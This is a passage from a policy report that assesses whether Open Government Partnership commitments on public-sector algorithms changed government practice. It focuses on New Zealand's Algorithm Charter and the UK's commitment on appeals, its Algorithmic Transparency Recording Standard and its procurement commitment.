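The Challenge commitments should eventually provide better evidence. In its 2026 annual report, the Open Government Partnership says that more than half of the Challenge commitments the IRM has assessed are highly ambitious, compared with an OGP average of 18%. (The dashboard's figure of 43% presumably uses a looser cut-off.) But the Challenge figure covers every subject, digital governance is not among the most common areas, and governments choose which promises to enter. The annual report describes the first wave as just moving from drafting to action, so most of the six AI commitments cannot yet have a meaningful score for completion or results.

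### Mostly transparency

According to the 2023 fact sheet, nearly all digital governance commitments involved transparency, about half involved public participation, and almost none involved public accountability. The OGP uses "accountability" to mean that officials have to justify what they did, act on criticism, and accept responsibility when they fail.

This finding is probably older than its date suggests, because the early edition contains the same sentence and a footnote in both editions dates the data to March 2019. It may therefore describe a couple of dozen early promises rather than the 62 that governments had made by 2023. The shortage is also not limited to AI. *Vital Signs* (2021), Falla Lopez's review for the Open Government Partnership (OGP), shows that commitments with accountability elements had declined across all subjects.

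The six AI commitments in the Challenge suggest a modest change. The registers in Scotland and the Valencian Community and the guide in Buenos Aires are mainly about transparency, while Italy's and Colombia's commitments are mainly about participation. Only Austin's offers accountability in the OGP's sense, though Scotland also promises to name a contact for questions about each system. Participation has become a purpose in its own right. The share of commitments offering accountability has risen from almost none to one in six, though in a group this small that could be chance.

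None of the six commits to a right to appeal automated decisions. Promised public participation may also be limited in practice. *Public Participation in Open Digital Government* (2025), a report by the British campaign group Connected by Data, found that the vast majority of recent digital projects gave the public only limited space to take part, and that many relied on experts and industry instead.

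The imbalance matters because publishing information is only halfway to constraint, and transparency commitments leave the later steps to journalists, courts and campaigners.

### The first wave of policies

Governments outside the OGP were also experimenting with such rules. In August 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the OGP published *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector*, which they called the first global study of these rules. The researchers collected more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. They interviewed officials and civil society members in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, New Zealand, Canada and Chile, as well as in Amsterdam and New York. They also held a workshop with the Open Algorithms Network, a group of governments carrying out OGP commitments on the subject.

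The researchers sorted the policies into eight kinds:

- principles and guidelines, such as the UK's Data Ethics Framework
- prohibitions and moratoria, mostly on facial recognition
- transparency measures, including registers and published source code
- impact assessments
- audits and inspections
- independent oversight bodies
- rights to a hearing and appeal
- conditions on procurement

They found that binding law and clear incentives inside agencies made enforcement of such policies more consistent, and that pressure from journalists and campaigners also helped. Most governments had nonetheless acted through voluntary measures or executive orders, hoping that legislation would follow. Vague definitions were a major obstacle, because officials could not tell whether their software counted as an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system". Rules could also be too narrow. Some of the European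 Union's data protection rules, for example, apply only to decisions made with no human involvement, so they do not cover decisions by a caseworker who nearly always accepts the software's score.

The researchers also found that published information needs to suit its readers, since source code is of little use to a family that has lost a benefit. Most policies had no formal way for the public to take part, and it became unclear who was responsible when several agencies and a vendor shared one system. Early advocates of impact assessments hoped that affected communities would help define the harms, but agencies conducted most assessments internally and often did not publish them.

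The study is now mainly useful as a record of what governments already knew how to do in 2021. Comparing its eight kinds of policy with the action plans makes it easier to see what the plans are missing. The researchers did not try to judge whether the policies had worked, because most dated from 2019 or later. They looked mainly at North America and Europe, relied heavily on people who ran the policies, and left out whistleblowing and investigative journalism. They also finished before governments began adopting chatbots and other generative AI.

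### What governments rarely promise

None of the six AI commitments in the Challenge bans a use of AI or sets rules for police, border, intelligence or military systems, and only Austin's deals with purchasing. Two older commitments come closer. In 2020 the Netherlands promised more transparency in how it buys algorithms. In 2019 Mexico promised to bring together experts and agencies to revise the rules on intercepting private communications. The *New York Times* had reported that the government spent US$80 million on spyware that it used against journalists, lawyers and human rights defenders. Such surveillance had helped break up Mexico's collaboration with civil society in the OGP, so the promise was partly meant to repair the partnership.

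The gap on purchasing is the most serious one. The OGP warns that governance becomes much harder to add once an agency has bought a system and depends on the vendor. Civil society groups had drafted a commitment to address this by September 2023, when they held a workshop alongside the OGP's summit in Tallinn. The draft, as Davies describes it in *Meeting the digital governance challenge*, would give each city a group of officials, workers, civil society members and informed citizens to oversee technology purchases. The group could ask questions, examine large contracts and publish reports. The draft covers all technology because a rule limited to purchases of "AI" would miss the AI features that companies now add to products governments already own, such as office software.

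One explanation for the gaps is that these subjects fall outside open government, which is a good explanation for the lack of outright bans. A city that bans facial recognition may protect its residents very well without making its government any more open, so the IRM could give a strong constraint a poor rating. Governments that want a ban also have better tools. The 2021 study found bans in Portland, Oakland and San Francisco, all made through local legislation, and a moratorium in Morocco, imposed by the data protection authority. Morocco is an OGP member and has entered many commitments in the Challenge, but none on AI. The absence of bans from action plans is therefore weak evidence that governments are unwilling to adopt them.

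The explanation is much weaker for purchasing and the police. The OGP recommends purchasing guidelines, and both editions of its fact sheet urge members to limit abusive surveillance. ICNL's *Enhancing Digital Civic Space Through the OGP Process* (2023), a guide by a non-profit law centre, asks governments to keep discriminatory tools out of all levels of decision-making. Members also make commitments about the police that don't involve software. Kaduna State in Nigeria promised in the Challenge to improve oversight of arbitrary arrest, long detention without trial and torture. If those subjects belong in an action plan, a list of the software that police use to pick suspects does too.

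Officials can reply that disclosure would help criminals evade the systems. This is sometimes true, and the 2021 researchers accepted that there are convincing arguments for secrecy in some cases. But they also described the debate over a New York law requiring disclosure about police surveillance tools, in which experts told the city council that the law demanded far too little detail to help anyone evade them. A government could take the same approach in an action plan by publishing which systems the police use and for what purpose, while keeping the technical details secret.

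Avoidance is therefore the likelier explanation for these two gaps, though it need not be deliberate. The bodies leading the six AI commitments include a youth council, an innovation office, a transparency directorate and a president's office, but no police force, border agency or defence ministry. A transparency office can promise its own guide or register, but not that the police will stop using a tool. A ministry that dislikes such a promise only has to stay away from the drafting. Interior ministries do take part when the subject suits them. Guatemala's helps lead a commitment on violence against women, and Spain's shares responsibility for one on access to information.

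The drafting records could show how often governments reject such proposals or weaken them, as New Zealand did with a civil society proposal on algorithms.

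## Did New Zealand's Algorithm Charter change how agencies use algorithms?

New Zealand made promises about algorithms in two successive action plans, and officials, consultants and academics have since reviewed the results. The promises led several agencies to change their routines, and some to publish lists of their algorithms for the first time. But the reviews contain no example of a system that an agency altered or dropped as a result.

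### From a review to a charter

In its 2018–2020 plan, the government promised to review the algorithms that agencies used in their operations. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, led the work. After the review, the government would consider next steps with civil society and update the commitment accordingly. According to the Open Government Partnership's *New Zealand Transitional Results Report 2018–2021*, the aim was for the public to know about these algorithms and have confidence in how government used them.

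Stats NZ collected details from agencies and published an assessment report in 2018. In June 2019, the ministers responsible for data and digital matters endorsed a charter, according to Stats NZ's *Feedback from agencies on the Algorithm Charter*. Stats NZ then published a draft, took public comments for two months, and circulated a revised text to agencies, which disagreed about how much the charter should cover. They had already disagreed about whether to have a voluntary charter at all. Stats NZ's *Report to the Minister of Statistics* records that some thought it was "too little" and others feared it would stifle innovation.

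James Shaw, the Minister of Statistics, launched the charter in July 2020 with 21 signatories. Those listed in the Green Party's *New Algorithm Charter a world-first* include the welfare ministry, the tax department, the prison service and the Defence Force. The police joined later.

The IRM rated the commitment complete but found only a "marginal" change in government practice, the middle mark on its five-point scale at the time. Academics and civil society groups told the IRM that the changes made after the consultation reflected what agencies wanted rather than what the community had said. They called the final text "watered down", though they were pleased that so many agencies had signed it.

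### What the signatories promised

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) (Aotearoa is the Māori name for the country) contains six commitments:

- Transparency: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions.
- Partnership: build a Māori perspective into the development and use of algorithms, in line with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs.
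- People: engage with groups that have an interest in algorithms, and consult those whom the algorithms affect.
- Data: understand the limits of the data, and identify and manage bias.
- Privacy, ethics and human rights: have peers regularly review algorithms for unintended consequences, and act on what they find.
- Human oversight: name a contact for public inquiries, give people a way to challenge decisions, and explain what part humans play in them.

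The last commitment goes further than the newer AI promises in the Open Gov Challenge, none of which offers people a way to appeal an automated decision.

How strongly the charter applies to an algorithm depends on the algorithm's risk. An agency rates how likely the algorithm is to cause unintended harm (improbable, occasional or probable) and how serious and widespread that harm would be (low, moderate or high), then combines the two into an overall risk rating. The agency "could" apply the charter to a low-risk algorithm, "should" apply it to a moderate-risk one, and "must" apply it to a high-risk one. For example, software that sorts incoming letters would probably rate low, since a mistake delays a reply by a day or two. A score that helps decide whose benefits to investigate should rate high.

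The charter also has no technical definition of an algorithm. Its drafters reasoned that a simple formula can do as much harm as a neural network, so technique was the wrong basis for a definition. This is a good argument, but without a definition, each agency decides which of its software counts.

Each agency decides for itself whether to sign the charter, which software to include, how risky each item is, and whether it has done enough to comply. The charter has no sanctions and no formal process for monitoring compliance, and the Government Chief Data Steward, the role through which Stats NZ leads on data across government, cannot enforce it.

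### The first-year review

The charter called for a review after twelve months, and Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to conduct it. Taylor Fry reported in December 2021, by which time the charter had 27 signatories, covering more than half of government departments. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021) draws on interviews with ten outside experts and with 14 agencies chosen as the most likely to have high-risk algorithms. The consultants also read internal policies and sent questionnaires to other agencies, including some that had not signed.

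The terms of reference excluded the charter's text, its voluntary nature and its outcomes. The consultants therefore could not propose making it binding, and they did not examine whether it had led to better treatment for anyone.

The consultants found "almost universal support" for the charter, which is less impressive given that few agencies thought it imposed much of a burden. One agency that made sophisticated use of algorithms had declined to sign because it feared it lacked the resources to comply. The consultants thought it might have overestimated the work, but also that it was better placed than most to judge.

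Most signatories had changed something at least partly because of the charter. They had written risk policies, set up ethics committees, hired staff, or reviewed which algorithms they used. Some had begun asking vendors harder questions about bias and how a model reaches its results. Data teams said executives were now more attentive, which made it easier to raise concerns early. Some agencies had published lists of their algorithms, and the consultants concluded that in most cases this "wouldn't have happened without the influence of the charter".

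That is the strongest causal claim anyone has made for the charter. But it rests mainly on agencies' own accounts, and the consultants were more cautious in their other findings. Agencies were adopting several other data ethics frameworks at the time, and the review says it was not always clear which changes would have happened without the charter.

The review also found many problems. Public reporting was "fragmented and incomplete". Agencies with hundreds of automated processes struggled to decide which ones counted. Some thought the risk matrix was easy to game because each agency rated its own algorithms, and some believed another agency had underrated the risk of one of its key algorithms. Agencies had worked largely alone, with nobody to ask for advice. People had few ways to question an algorithm's part in a decision about them, despite the charter's commitment on human oversight.

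The consultants made 24 recommendations, which they called "considerations". They scored each one out of five for importance and for ease. The ease score combined the effort required with how clear the solution was.

### A second commitment

The 2022–2024 plan included a commitment to embed the charter across government. The plan's drafters cited the review as evidence that the charter had been "influential in changing practice", according to the text reproduced in the Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*. They left out the review's doubts about whether the charter had caused the changes, and they dropped the words "in most cases" from its finding about published lists.

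Stats NZ promised a community of practice where agencies could share experience, a plan for carrying out the review's main recommendations, and tools and guidance. The community held five meetings between June 2023 and July 2024. In December 2023 Stats NZ published a phased plan and an Algorithm Impact Assessment Toolkit. The toolkit starts with a short test of whether an automated decision would materially affect people. If it would, the agency answers a longer set of questions, from the business case to monitoring after launch. The short test also gave the charter a clearer scope.

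Salinger Privacy, a consultancy, compared the toolkit favourably with 14 other frameworks from New Zealand and Australia, and the OECD added it to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Both judged the toolkit on its design, because agencies had barely had time to use it.

The IRM rated the commitment's potential Modest, its completion Substantial and its early results Moderate. The Moderate rating does not necessarily show progress from the "marginal" result of the earlier commitment, because the IRM changed its scale in between. Launching a charter with 21 signatories was arguably the larger achievement.

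The Moderate rating is also generous because of the evidence behind it. The Open Government Partnership's report cites as results the toolkit, the meetings, a police policy on new technology, and guidance on generative AI that another part of government issued in February 2025, after the plan had ended. The toolkit and the meetings are the promised activities, not their results. The report does not show that the commitment caused the police policy or the AI guidance.

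In *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, Bocacao sorted the review's proposals that called for action into seven groups and judged that the government had completed two. The table shows some of these results beside the consultants' scores.

| Proposal in the 2021 review | Importance | Ease | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community of practice | 5 | 4 | Stats NZ set one up in 2023 |
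| More detailed risk assessment tool | 3 | 3 | Stats NZ published the toolkit in 2023 |
| Detailed guidance on measuring bias | 5 | 2 | Partial: the toolkit points to the welfare ministry's guide, which predates generative AI |
| New ways for citizens to take part | 4 | 2 | No public evidence of progress |
| Annually updated register of algorithms | 4 | 2 | A central store of agency registers, due by 2027 |
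| Oversight body | 4 | 1 | No public evidence of progress; a new AI expert panel has no oversight powers |

Officials finished the easier proposals. Most of the ones they left undone would have exposed agencies to outside scrutiny. Unwillingness only partly explains this, since the consultants rated the register and the oversight body as hard to carry out. The IRM also reports that Stats NZ lacked the money to carry out some recommendations and to consult as widely as it had planned.

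### What agencies have published since

Outsiders can check an agency's impact assessment only if it is published, though an unpublished one can still improve a system. In June 2025, 18 months after releasing the toolkit, Stats NZ told the IRM that it knew of no agency that had published a completed assessment. The toolkit recommends assessments for higher-risk algorithms but doesn't require them. According to Bocacao, agencies that introduced AI tools had carried out only privacy assessments, which cover a narrower set of questions.

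The published lists have not done much better. Bocacao (2026) searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" in December 2025 for *Unified Guidance Is All You Need*, a master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington. The search found one self-reported, agency-wide stocktake, on a Ministry of Justice page that the review had praised four years earlier.

A search like this might miss a list headed "AI tools", and Bocacao may have excluded the stocktake that the police had commissioned and released by 2021. Agencies also disclose some assessments when people file official information requests about the charter. The Ministry of Social Development's *The Ministry's implementation of the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa* (2024) is a reply to one such request. So the charter gives a persistent requester something to ask about, but it has not led agencies to publish much without being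 asked. Government is also using far more of this software than before. In one survey by the Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads the public service's use of technology, 70 organisations reported 272 uses of AI.

Bocacao found that, as of March 2026, most agencies that use algorithms had signed the charter. Those that had not included the customs service, the intelligence agencies, the Treasury and Health New Zealand, which has run the public hospitals since 2022. The customs service's absence matters more than most because the law explicitly allows it to use automated systems for any of its statutory functions.

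### Did any system change?

The best evidence that the charter affected software is the 2021 review's finding that some agencies chose a simpler, less accurate model over a more complex one to keep human oversight workable. If true, the charter changed what the state deployed. But the review doesn't name the agencies or the models, and the claim comes from officials describing their own good conduct.

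The police have done more than most agencies to document how they make decisions about algorithms. They used their stocktake to draft a policy for managing algorithms from design to retirement, which cites the charter's commitments. In July 2024 they published rules for trialling or adopting new technology, including AI. Such rules could stop a harmful tool before an officer uses it. Neither the IRM nor the 2021 review reports a case of this, though there would be little public record of a tool that the police quietly rejected.

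Staff at the Ministry of Social Development, which runs the welfare system, wrote a detailed guide to help data scientists apply the charter and a related privacy framework. The ministry has also had its own standard for automated decisions since 2022. In April 2025 the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported criticism of the ministry's use of AI for job seekers. One critic said the ministry had to consult the communities affected and that technology had overtaken its safeguards. The ministry replied that it was reviewing the standard with the privacy commissioner.

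This case shows both the charter's usefulness and its weakness. The ministry had signed a promise to consult people affected by its algorithms, and RNZ could point to its signature. But five years after signing, the ministry still faced the complaint that it had failed to consult properly. The pressure came from critics and journalists, and the document under review was the ministry's own standard.

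### Why the next plan leaves algorithms out

The 2026–2027 plan has four commitments, none of which concerns algorithms: a review of how agencies handle whistleblowing, a tool for assessing corruption risk, a discussion paper on officials who move to private jobs, and options for disclosing senior leaders' conflicts of interest.

The omission follows from rules the government set before drafting began, after it had considered leaving the OGP. The Public Service Commission's *New Zealand's National Action Plans under the Open Government Partnership* explains that the minister wanted a focused plan that matched the government's priorities. Ideas were most likely to succeed if they supported the commission's existing work on integrity, needed no extra money, and fit with what ministers and agencies were "already working on".

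These rules almost guarantee a plan that doesn't constrain agencies, because the commission favoured ideas that were already under way. It had practical reasons for this, since unfunded promises help nobody and two of the eight commitments in the previous plan had not been delivered.

*PSC's reasoned response to potential OGP commitment ideas* lists three suggestions about AI from the workshops: using it to make decisions more consistent, researching its use in procurement, and extending the welfare ministry's standard for automated decisions across the public sector. Only the last would have put limits on other agencies. The Public Service Commission (PSC) rejected all three because they did not fit its integrity work closely enough and might need significant resources. It added that the Government Chief Digital Officer already led on AI.

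The Public Service Commissioner can legally issue mandatory standards only on integrity and conduct, according to the Public Service Commission's *New Zealand's Fourth Open Government Partnership Plan Self-Assessment Report 2025* (2025). A binding rule on algorithms would therefore have to come from someone else, such as Cabinet or Parliament.

The Government Chief Digital Officer's alternative, the *Public Service AI Work Programme*, instead aims to speed up the adoption of AI "by modelling best practice in safe and responsible AI use". Its 15 initiatives include an innovation lab, training for executives and agreements with suppliers. They also include a model for checking AI systems, a certification scheme, an annual survey, and a central repository of agencies' AI registers.

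The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* describes the repository, due by 2027, as a hub where agencies share resources "to drive AI usage", with no promise of public access. Bocacao treats it as the belated answer to the review's call for a register, and it may become one. But the consultants wanted a register so that the public could see which algorithms government used. A catalogue that helps one department copy another's chatbot would be useful, but it would do little to hold either department accountable for it.

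### Would the charter exist without the OGP?

New Zealand clearly reached the second step of the six-step ladder, since it made two promises and mostly kept them. It reached the third only in part, because a few agencies published lists but no agency published an impact assessment. It did better on the fourth, with new procedures at the police, the welfare ministry and elsewhere. The only evidence for the fifth is that some anonymous agencies chose simpler models.

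The last question is whether these changes would have happened anyway. Defenders of the OGP can argue that it deserves credit for whatever the charter achieved, because the charter would probably not exist without the OGP promise. The sequence of events partly supports them. The commitment called for a review and then next steps, and the charter was the next step. The drafters listed the OGP among the charter's foundations. The work also continued through the pandemic, which stopped or delayed several other commitments in the same plan.

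But the dates also suggest other causes. Officials were still writing to the minister about finalising the plan on 15 November 2018, and the plan is dated December. Stats NZ published its assessment report that same year, so it must have started collecting information before the government finalised its commitment to do so. The review was therefore probably under way regardless of the plan.

The drafters listed the OGP as one of six foundations for the charter. The others included principles for the safe use of data and analytics, which the Privacy Commissioner and the Chief Data Steward had issued in 2018, a major 2019 report on government AI by university researchers, and frameworks that the welfare agencies were developing. At the launch, Shaw's party attributed the charter to a recommendation by the Chief Data Steward and the Chief Digital Officer.

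Some statement of principles on algorithms would therefore probably have appeared around 2020 without the OGP. The OGP may have brought it forward or led officials to consult more widely. But civil society felt that officials had listened least during the consultation, so it is hard to credit the OGP with a stronger text.

The charter also adds less to existing law than it seems to. Bocacao compared its commitments with existing law and found that statutes already cover many of the same subjects, including privacy, discrimination and people's right to learn the reasons for decisions about them. The charter mainly adds commitments to consultation, partnership with Māori and publishing information without being asked. Agencies told the 2021 consultants that they were unsure how to carry out the partnership commitment, and few have kept publishing the information.

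The case for the second commitment is similar. The consultants had already recommended the community of practice and a better assessment tool. The plan scheduled tools and guidance for the second half of 2024, but Stats NZ released the toolkit in December 2023. Finishing a year early is to the agency's credit, but it also suggests the work did not depend on the plan.

The OGP's clearest contribution was its follow-up checks. Without the IRM's questions in 2025, there might be no official statement that Stats NZ knew of no published assessments. That answer did not oblige the government to include algorithms in its next plan, and it left them out.

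## Did the United Kingdom's commitment change how departments use algorithms?

The British government made one commitment about algorithms in its first six action plans. It appeared in the fifth, which ran from January 2022 to the end of 2023, and concerned how people can challenge a decision that software helped to make, a problem that New Zealand's charter had left mostly unsolved. The commitment did almost nothing to help people appeal. Departments now publish far more about their algorithms than they did when the plan began, but they do so because of an order that the government issued outside the plan.

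### An objective about appeals, milestones about feasibility

According to the Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability (UK0100)*, the commitment aimed to help ensure "appropriate, clear and effective mechanisms" for citizens to challenge decisions supported by advanced algorithms. Civil society groups had complained that people often could not find such mechanisms when they needed them or learn whether an algorithm was involved, and that the mechanisms did not always work.

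The two milestones were much smaller. Officials would consult people inside and outside government to "gauge the feasibility" of a scoping exercise, which would map the existing legal requirements for appeals, with the aim of sharing the information with the public. They would also research what people knew and thought about existing ways to hold government to account for algorithms. The published timetable gives this research a start date of April 2022 and an end date of March 2022. Publicity campaigns and new guidance for officials might follow in the long term.

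Under a literal reading, officials could have met the first milestone by concluding that the mapping was not feasible. Even a finished map would only have described rights people already had.

If a risk score flagged a man's claim for housing support and stalled it, a government that had achieved the objective would tell him about the score and whom to ask for a review. If it had met only the milestones, it would have discussed whether to study his legal rights and might have asked people like him whether they knew of any such rights.

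### Complete, with no notable results

In the Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* on the plan, the IRM rated the commitment verifiable and relevant to open government, with Unclear potential. It rated completion as Complete but early results as No Notable Results. The commitment's text did not indicate what would change, and activities this small are easy to finish.

Officials did the scoping work while preparing the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. They decided it would be inappropriate to put appeal mechanisms in the bill while the government was still piloting its new reporting standard for algorithms. The standard still wasn't ready when ministers introduced a new version of the bill in March 2023. The unfinished standard was a weak reason to leave out appeals. A public record helps people discover that an algorithm affected their case, but the government can give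 them a right to challenge the decision before that record exists.

Even the rating of Complete looks lenient. As evidence for the research milestone, the IRM cites the completed reporting standard, an open call for feedback, and roundtables with around 100 private-sector representatives. None of these is research into what the public knows about appeals. The IRM mentions elsewhere that officials researched public perceptions, but it reports no findings and does not mention a published map of legal requirements.

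The IRM blames the wording of the commitment, which identified the need for a mapping study but "did not explicitly entail implementing the findings". This is part of its general criticism that many of the plan's commitments had ambitious objectives but vague milestones.

Part of the explanation may be how the government finished the plan, which it drafted while under OGP review for breaking the consultation rules. When ministers approved the text, many proposals lost activities or changed significantly, and the outsiders who had worked on them were not told why. The IRM does not report whether this happened to the algorithms commitment, but it would explain why such a large objective had such small milestones. Unlike public contracts, algorithms also had no standing group of officials and civil society members who could object.

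### The reporting standard

Officials were waiting for the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template on which a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records together on its website.

In November 2020, before the plan existed, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on data and AI, recommended a mandatory transparency duty for public bodies whose algorithms significantly influence important decisions about people. The government published the standard a year later, without the duty. It began piloting it in early 2022 and released the first records that June.

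The government announced the duty on 6 February 2024, in its response to a consultation on its AI white paper. Accounts differ on the date because the rollout was slow. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, dates the mandatory phase to 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives March 2024 as the start of the rollout. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which set the duty's limits, was published on 17 December 2024, more than ten months after the announcement.

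The duty has no basis in statute. A government standards body endorsed the ATRS, and the permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each department, approved its scope. The duty is therefore an internal mandate, like Canada's rule on impact assessments.

The duty covers all central government departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. It also covers arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that carry out much of government's work, if they provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. It does not cover councils or police forces, although the government recommends the standard to them. It also excludes organisations not covered by the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies.

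A department must publish a record for a tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or that interacts with the public directly. The requirement depends on how the department uses the tool. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if an archive uses it to digitise old papers. It may need one if an agency uses it to read application forms, because misreading someone's handwriting could lead to them being denied a service. The requirement covers pilots as well as tools in full use, but not ordinary office use of an AI assistant, such as summarising meetings.

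The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials imagine that someone has requested the full record and publish whatever they would have released. They usually describe sensitive details more vaguely, for example by naming a type of data instead of the dataset. If they would refuse even to confirm that a tool exists, they publish nothing. The policy describes such cases as rare, but outsiders cannot check this because fully exempt tools do not appear in the register.

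### How many records

Departments published very few records while the standard was voluntary. The Government Digital Service counted 59 in May 2025 and had added 53 of them in the previous twelve months, so about six dated from the first two years.

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | First records |
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| December 2025 | 105 |
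| April 2026 | 125 |
| Undated, probably later in 2026 | 136 |

The January 2025 figure comes from PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025), and the December figure comes from the UK Cabinet Office's notes of that month's open-government forum. The article on the OECD website lists 125 records, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has the highest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies.

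Ministers have not always given up-to-date totals. On 28 November 2025, Ian Murray, a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told Parliament that government had published "over 36" records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). Five days later, the forum was told the figure was 105. Murray's figure may have come from a May 2025 post by the Government Digital Service, which mentions 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies.

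The timing strongly suggests that the duty caused much of the increase. It was not the only cause, since 15 of the 33 records in January 2025 came from outside central government, where the standard was only a recommendation. A government team also followed up with departments, and from July 2025 it offered to help public bodies list their tools and write records. A voluntary scheme with the same staff might have done better than the pilot.

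Very different tools also count equally toward the total. The register includes the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer, the system that helps decide which garages inspectors visit, and a council's tool for spotting tenants who are falling behind on their rent. Only the last two single out particular people or businesses for officials' attention.

### Which tools are missing

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. The service concludes that this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, but the reported completeness is limited to those tools.

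The claim does not cover arm's-length bodies, which include the prison and probation service, or any tool that a department adopted or noticed after March 2025. Departments also drew up their own lists, so a tool that nobody reported would not count as missing. In February 2026, in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Co-Creation Brief 2026* (2026), the IRM was still suggesting a commitment to ensure that departments register all their algorithms. That same month, a minister said the rollout was still in progress.

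Nobody has published an independent audit that compares the register with the tools departments use. An auditor would need a list of tools that departments had not compiled themselves, perhaps drawn from contract notices, replies to information requests and court papers. Without such an audit, we know from the rise to 136 that departments are reporting more, but not what share of their tools they report.

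The duty has changed procedures. Every organisation in scope must review its software to decide which tools affect the public, something many had presumably never done. The policy also asks public bodies to tell suppliers, in the invitation to tender, how much they will have to disclose. That could affect what departments buy, because a vendor unwilling to explain its product might not bid.

Evidence that any tool changed is harder to find. In its progress reports on the standard, the government does not name any tool that a department altered or dropped because it had to write a record. Its March 2026 evaluation looked at whether records increased public understanding and trust, not whether they changed departments' tools. Departments are supposed to mark a record as retired when they stop using the tool, so the register may eventually show which tools they abandon, though not necessarily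 why.

### How much came from the action plan

The order of events is evidence against the plan's influence. The official recommendation came out in November 2020, a month before drafting of the plan began. The standard already existed when the government published the plan on 31 January 2022, and the commitment describes the pilot as under way. Neither milestone required anyone to publish a record. The requirement to do so came through AI policy, five weeks after the plan ended.

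The register evidently did not depend on the OGP process to grow. The number of records rose from a handful to 105 between July 2024 and December 2025, while the British forum was not meeting. A new government also took office in that period and kept the duty.

The plan may deserve some credit. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK National Action Plan for Open Government 2021-2023 Implementation Self-assessment* (2025), data ethics was already among the plan's themes in December 2020, so officials and campaigners were discussing it in the year the government designed the standard. At the December 2025 forum, officials acknowledged that civil society played an "instrumental role" in developing the standard. But campaigners could also influence the design in other ways, including through the pilots and consultations, and no public record shows that an action-plan meeting changed the template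 or brought the duty forward.

Public scandal probably mattered too. In the summer of 2020, an algorithm that estimated grades for pupils who could not sit exams because of COVID-19 unfairly favoured those at private schools. The article on the OECD website uses the episode to explain why governments need a standard like the ATRS, but it does not show that the scandal led to the ATRS. The advisers behind the 2020 recommendation had started their review well before that summer, though the scandal must still have made the recommendation harder for ministers to ignore.

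The plan therefore probably contributed little. It gave campaigners a place to raise the subject of appeals and committed officials to looking into it. The extra disclosure came from expert advice, AI policy and an instruction to departments.

### The procurement commitment

The IRM rated all nine commitments in the plan as complete or substantially complete, but only one, on public procurement (government purchasing of goods and services), as having Significant results. That commitment is a useful comparison because its record is nearly the reverse of the algorithms commitment's.

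| | Algorithms | Procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Main promises | Gauge the feasibility of a study; research public awareness | New legislation, a central platform, numerical targets for publishing tenders and awards |
| Milestones missed | None, in the IRM's judgement | Several, including the target for publishing awards |
| Standing group with civil society | None | Open Contracting Advisory Group |
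| Potential | Unclear | Substantial |
| Completion | Complete | Substantial |
| Early results | No Notable Results | Significant |

Officials nearly met a target of publishing 95% of larger tenders, reaching 94.8% in the first period and 95.5% in the next. They missed the target of publishing 90% of central government's larger contract awards within 90 days. They also failed to publish promised reports on how much contract text departments black out, and they gave up on requiring all contracting authorities to adopt an international data standard, because the requirement did not fit the new law. (Notices on the new platform will follow the standard anyway.)

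The high score came from the Procurement Act 2023, which became law that October. It requires public bodies to publish notices throughout the life of a contract, from planning to termination. The IRM gave its rating before the Act took effect in February 2025, as its scoring rules allow.

The Act would probably have passed without the OGP, because it replaced European Union procurement rules that the United Kingdom no longer had to follow after leaving the Union. The IRM found that, across the plan, commitments linked to existing programmes did better because they already had staff and money. The Significant rating for procurement is therefore weak evidence that an open-government promise constrained the state.

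There is a stronger case that the OGP influenced the content of the Act. The advisory group had worked on contract data for years. One of its non-governmental members told the IRM that officials were willing to take civil society's concerns into account while drafting the bill, and officials later told the forum that outside challenge had improved the legislation. Outsiders did not get everything they wanted, and Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, warned that the Act lets ministers award contracts without competition in an emergency and gives Parliament too few safeguards against abuse.

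The government had a bill it could have used for each commitment. It had promised legislation on procurement, and an experienced group was there to press for it. On algorithms it had promised only a study, so officials broke no promise when they left appeals out of the data protection bill, and no group was in place to argue against the decision. The IRM counted that decision as part of the work when it rated the algorithms commitment Complete.

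### The government's own verdict

The Cabinet Office published its self-assessment of the plan on 4 December 2025, nearly two years after the plan ended. It reports substantial progress on many commitments and limited progress only on diversity and inclusion and on local transparency. It lists promotion of the ATRS among the highlights, calling it "one of the first initiatives of its kind globally". The IRM found no notable results from the algorithms commitment.

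Both verdicts can be true because the government points to the best-known achievement in the same policy area, while the IRM assesses what the commitment produced. The IRM's approach is the better test of whether the commitment constrained government. The standard is a real achievement, but the commitment did not promise it. The commitment was about ways for people to challenge decisions, and the Cabinet Office reports no progress on those.

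The Cabinet Office and the IRM nearly agree about the wording. The Cabinet Office admits that some commitments were vague, which caused confusion when officials reported on them, and that the final text differed substantially from what civil society and officials had drafted. Unlike the IRM, it does not name the algorithms commitment as an example.

### Why the next plans left algorithms out

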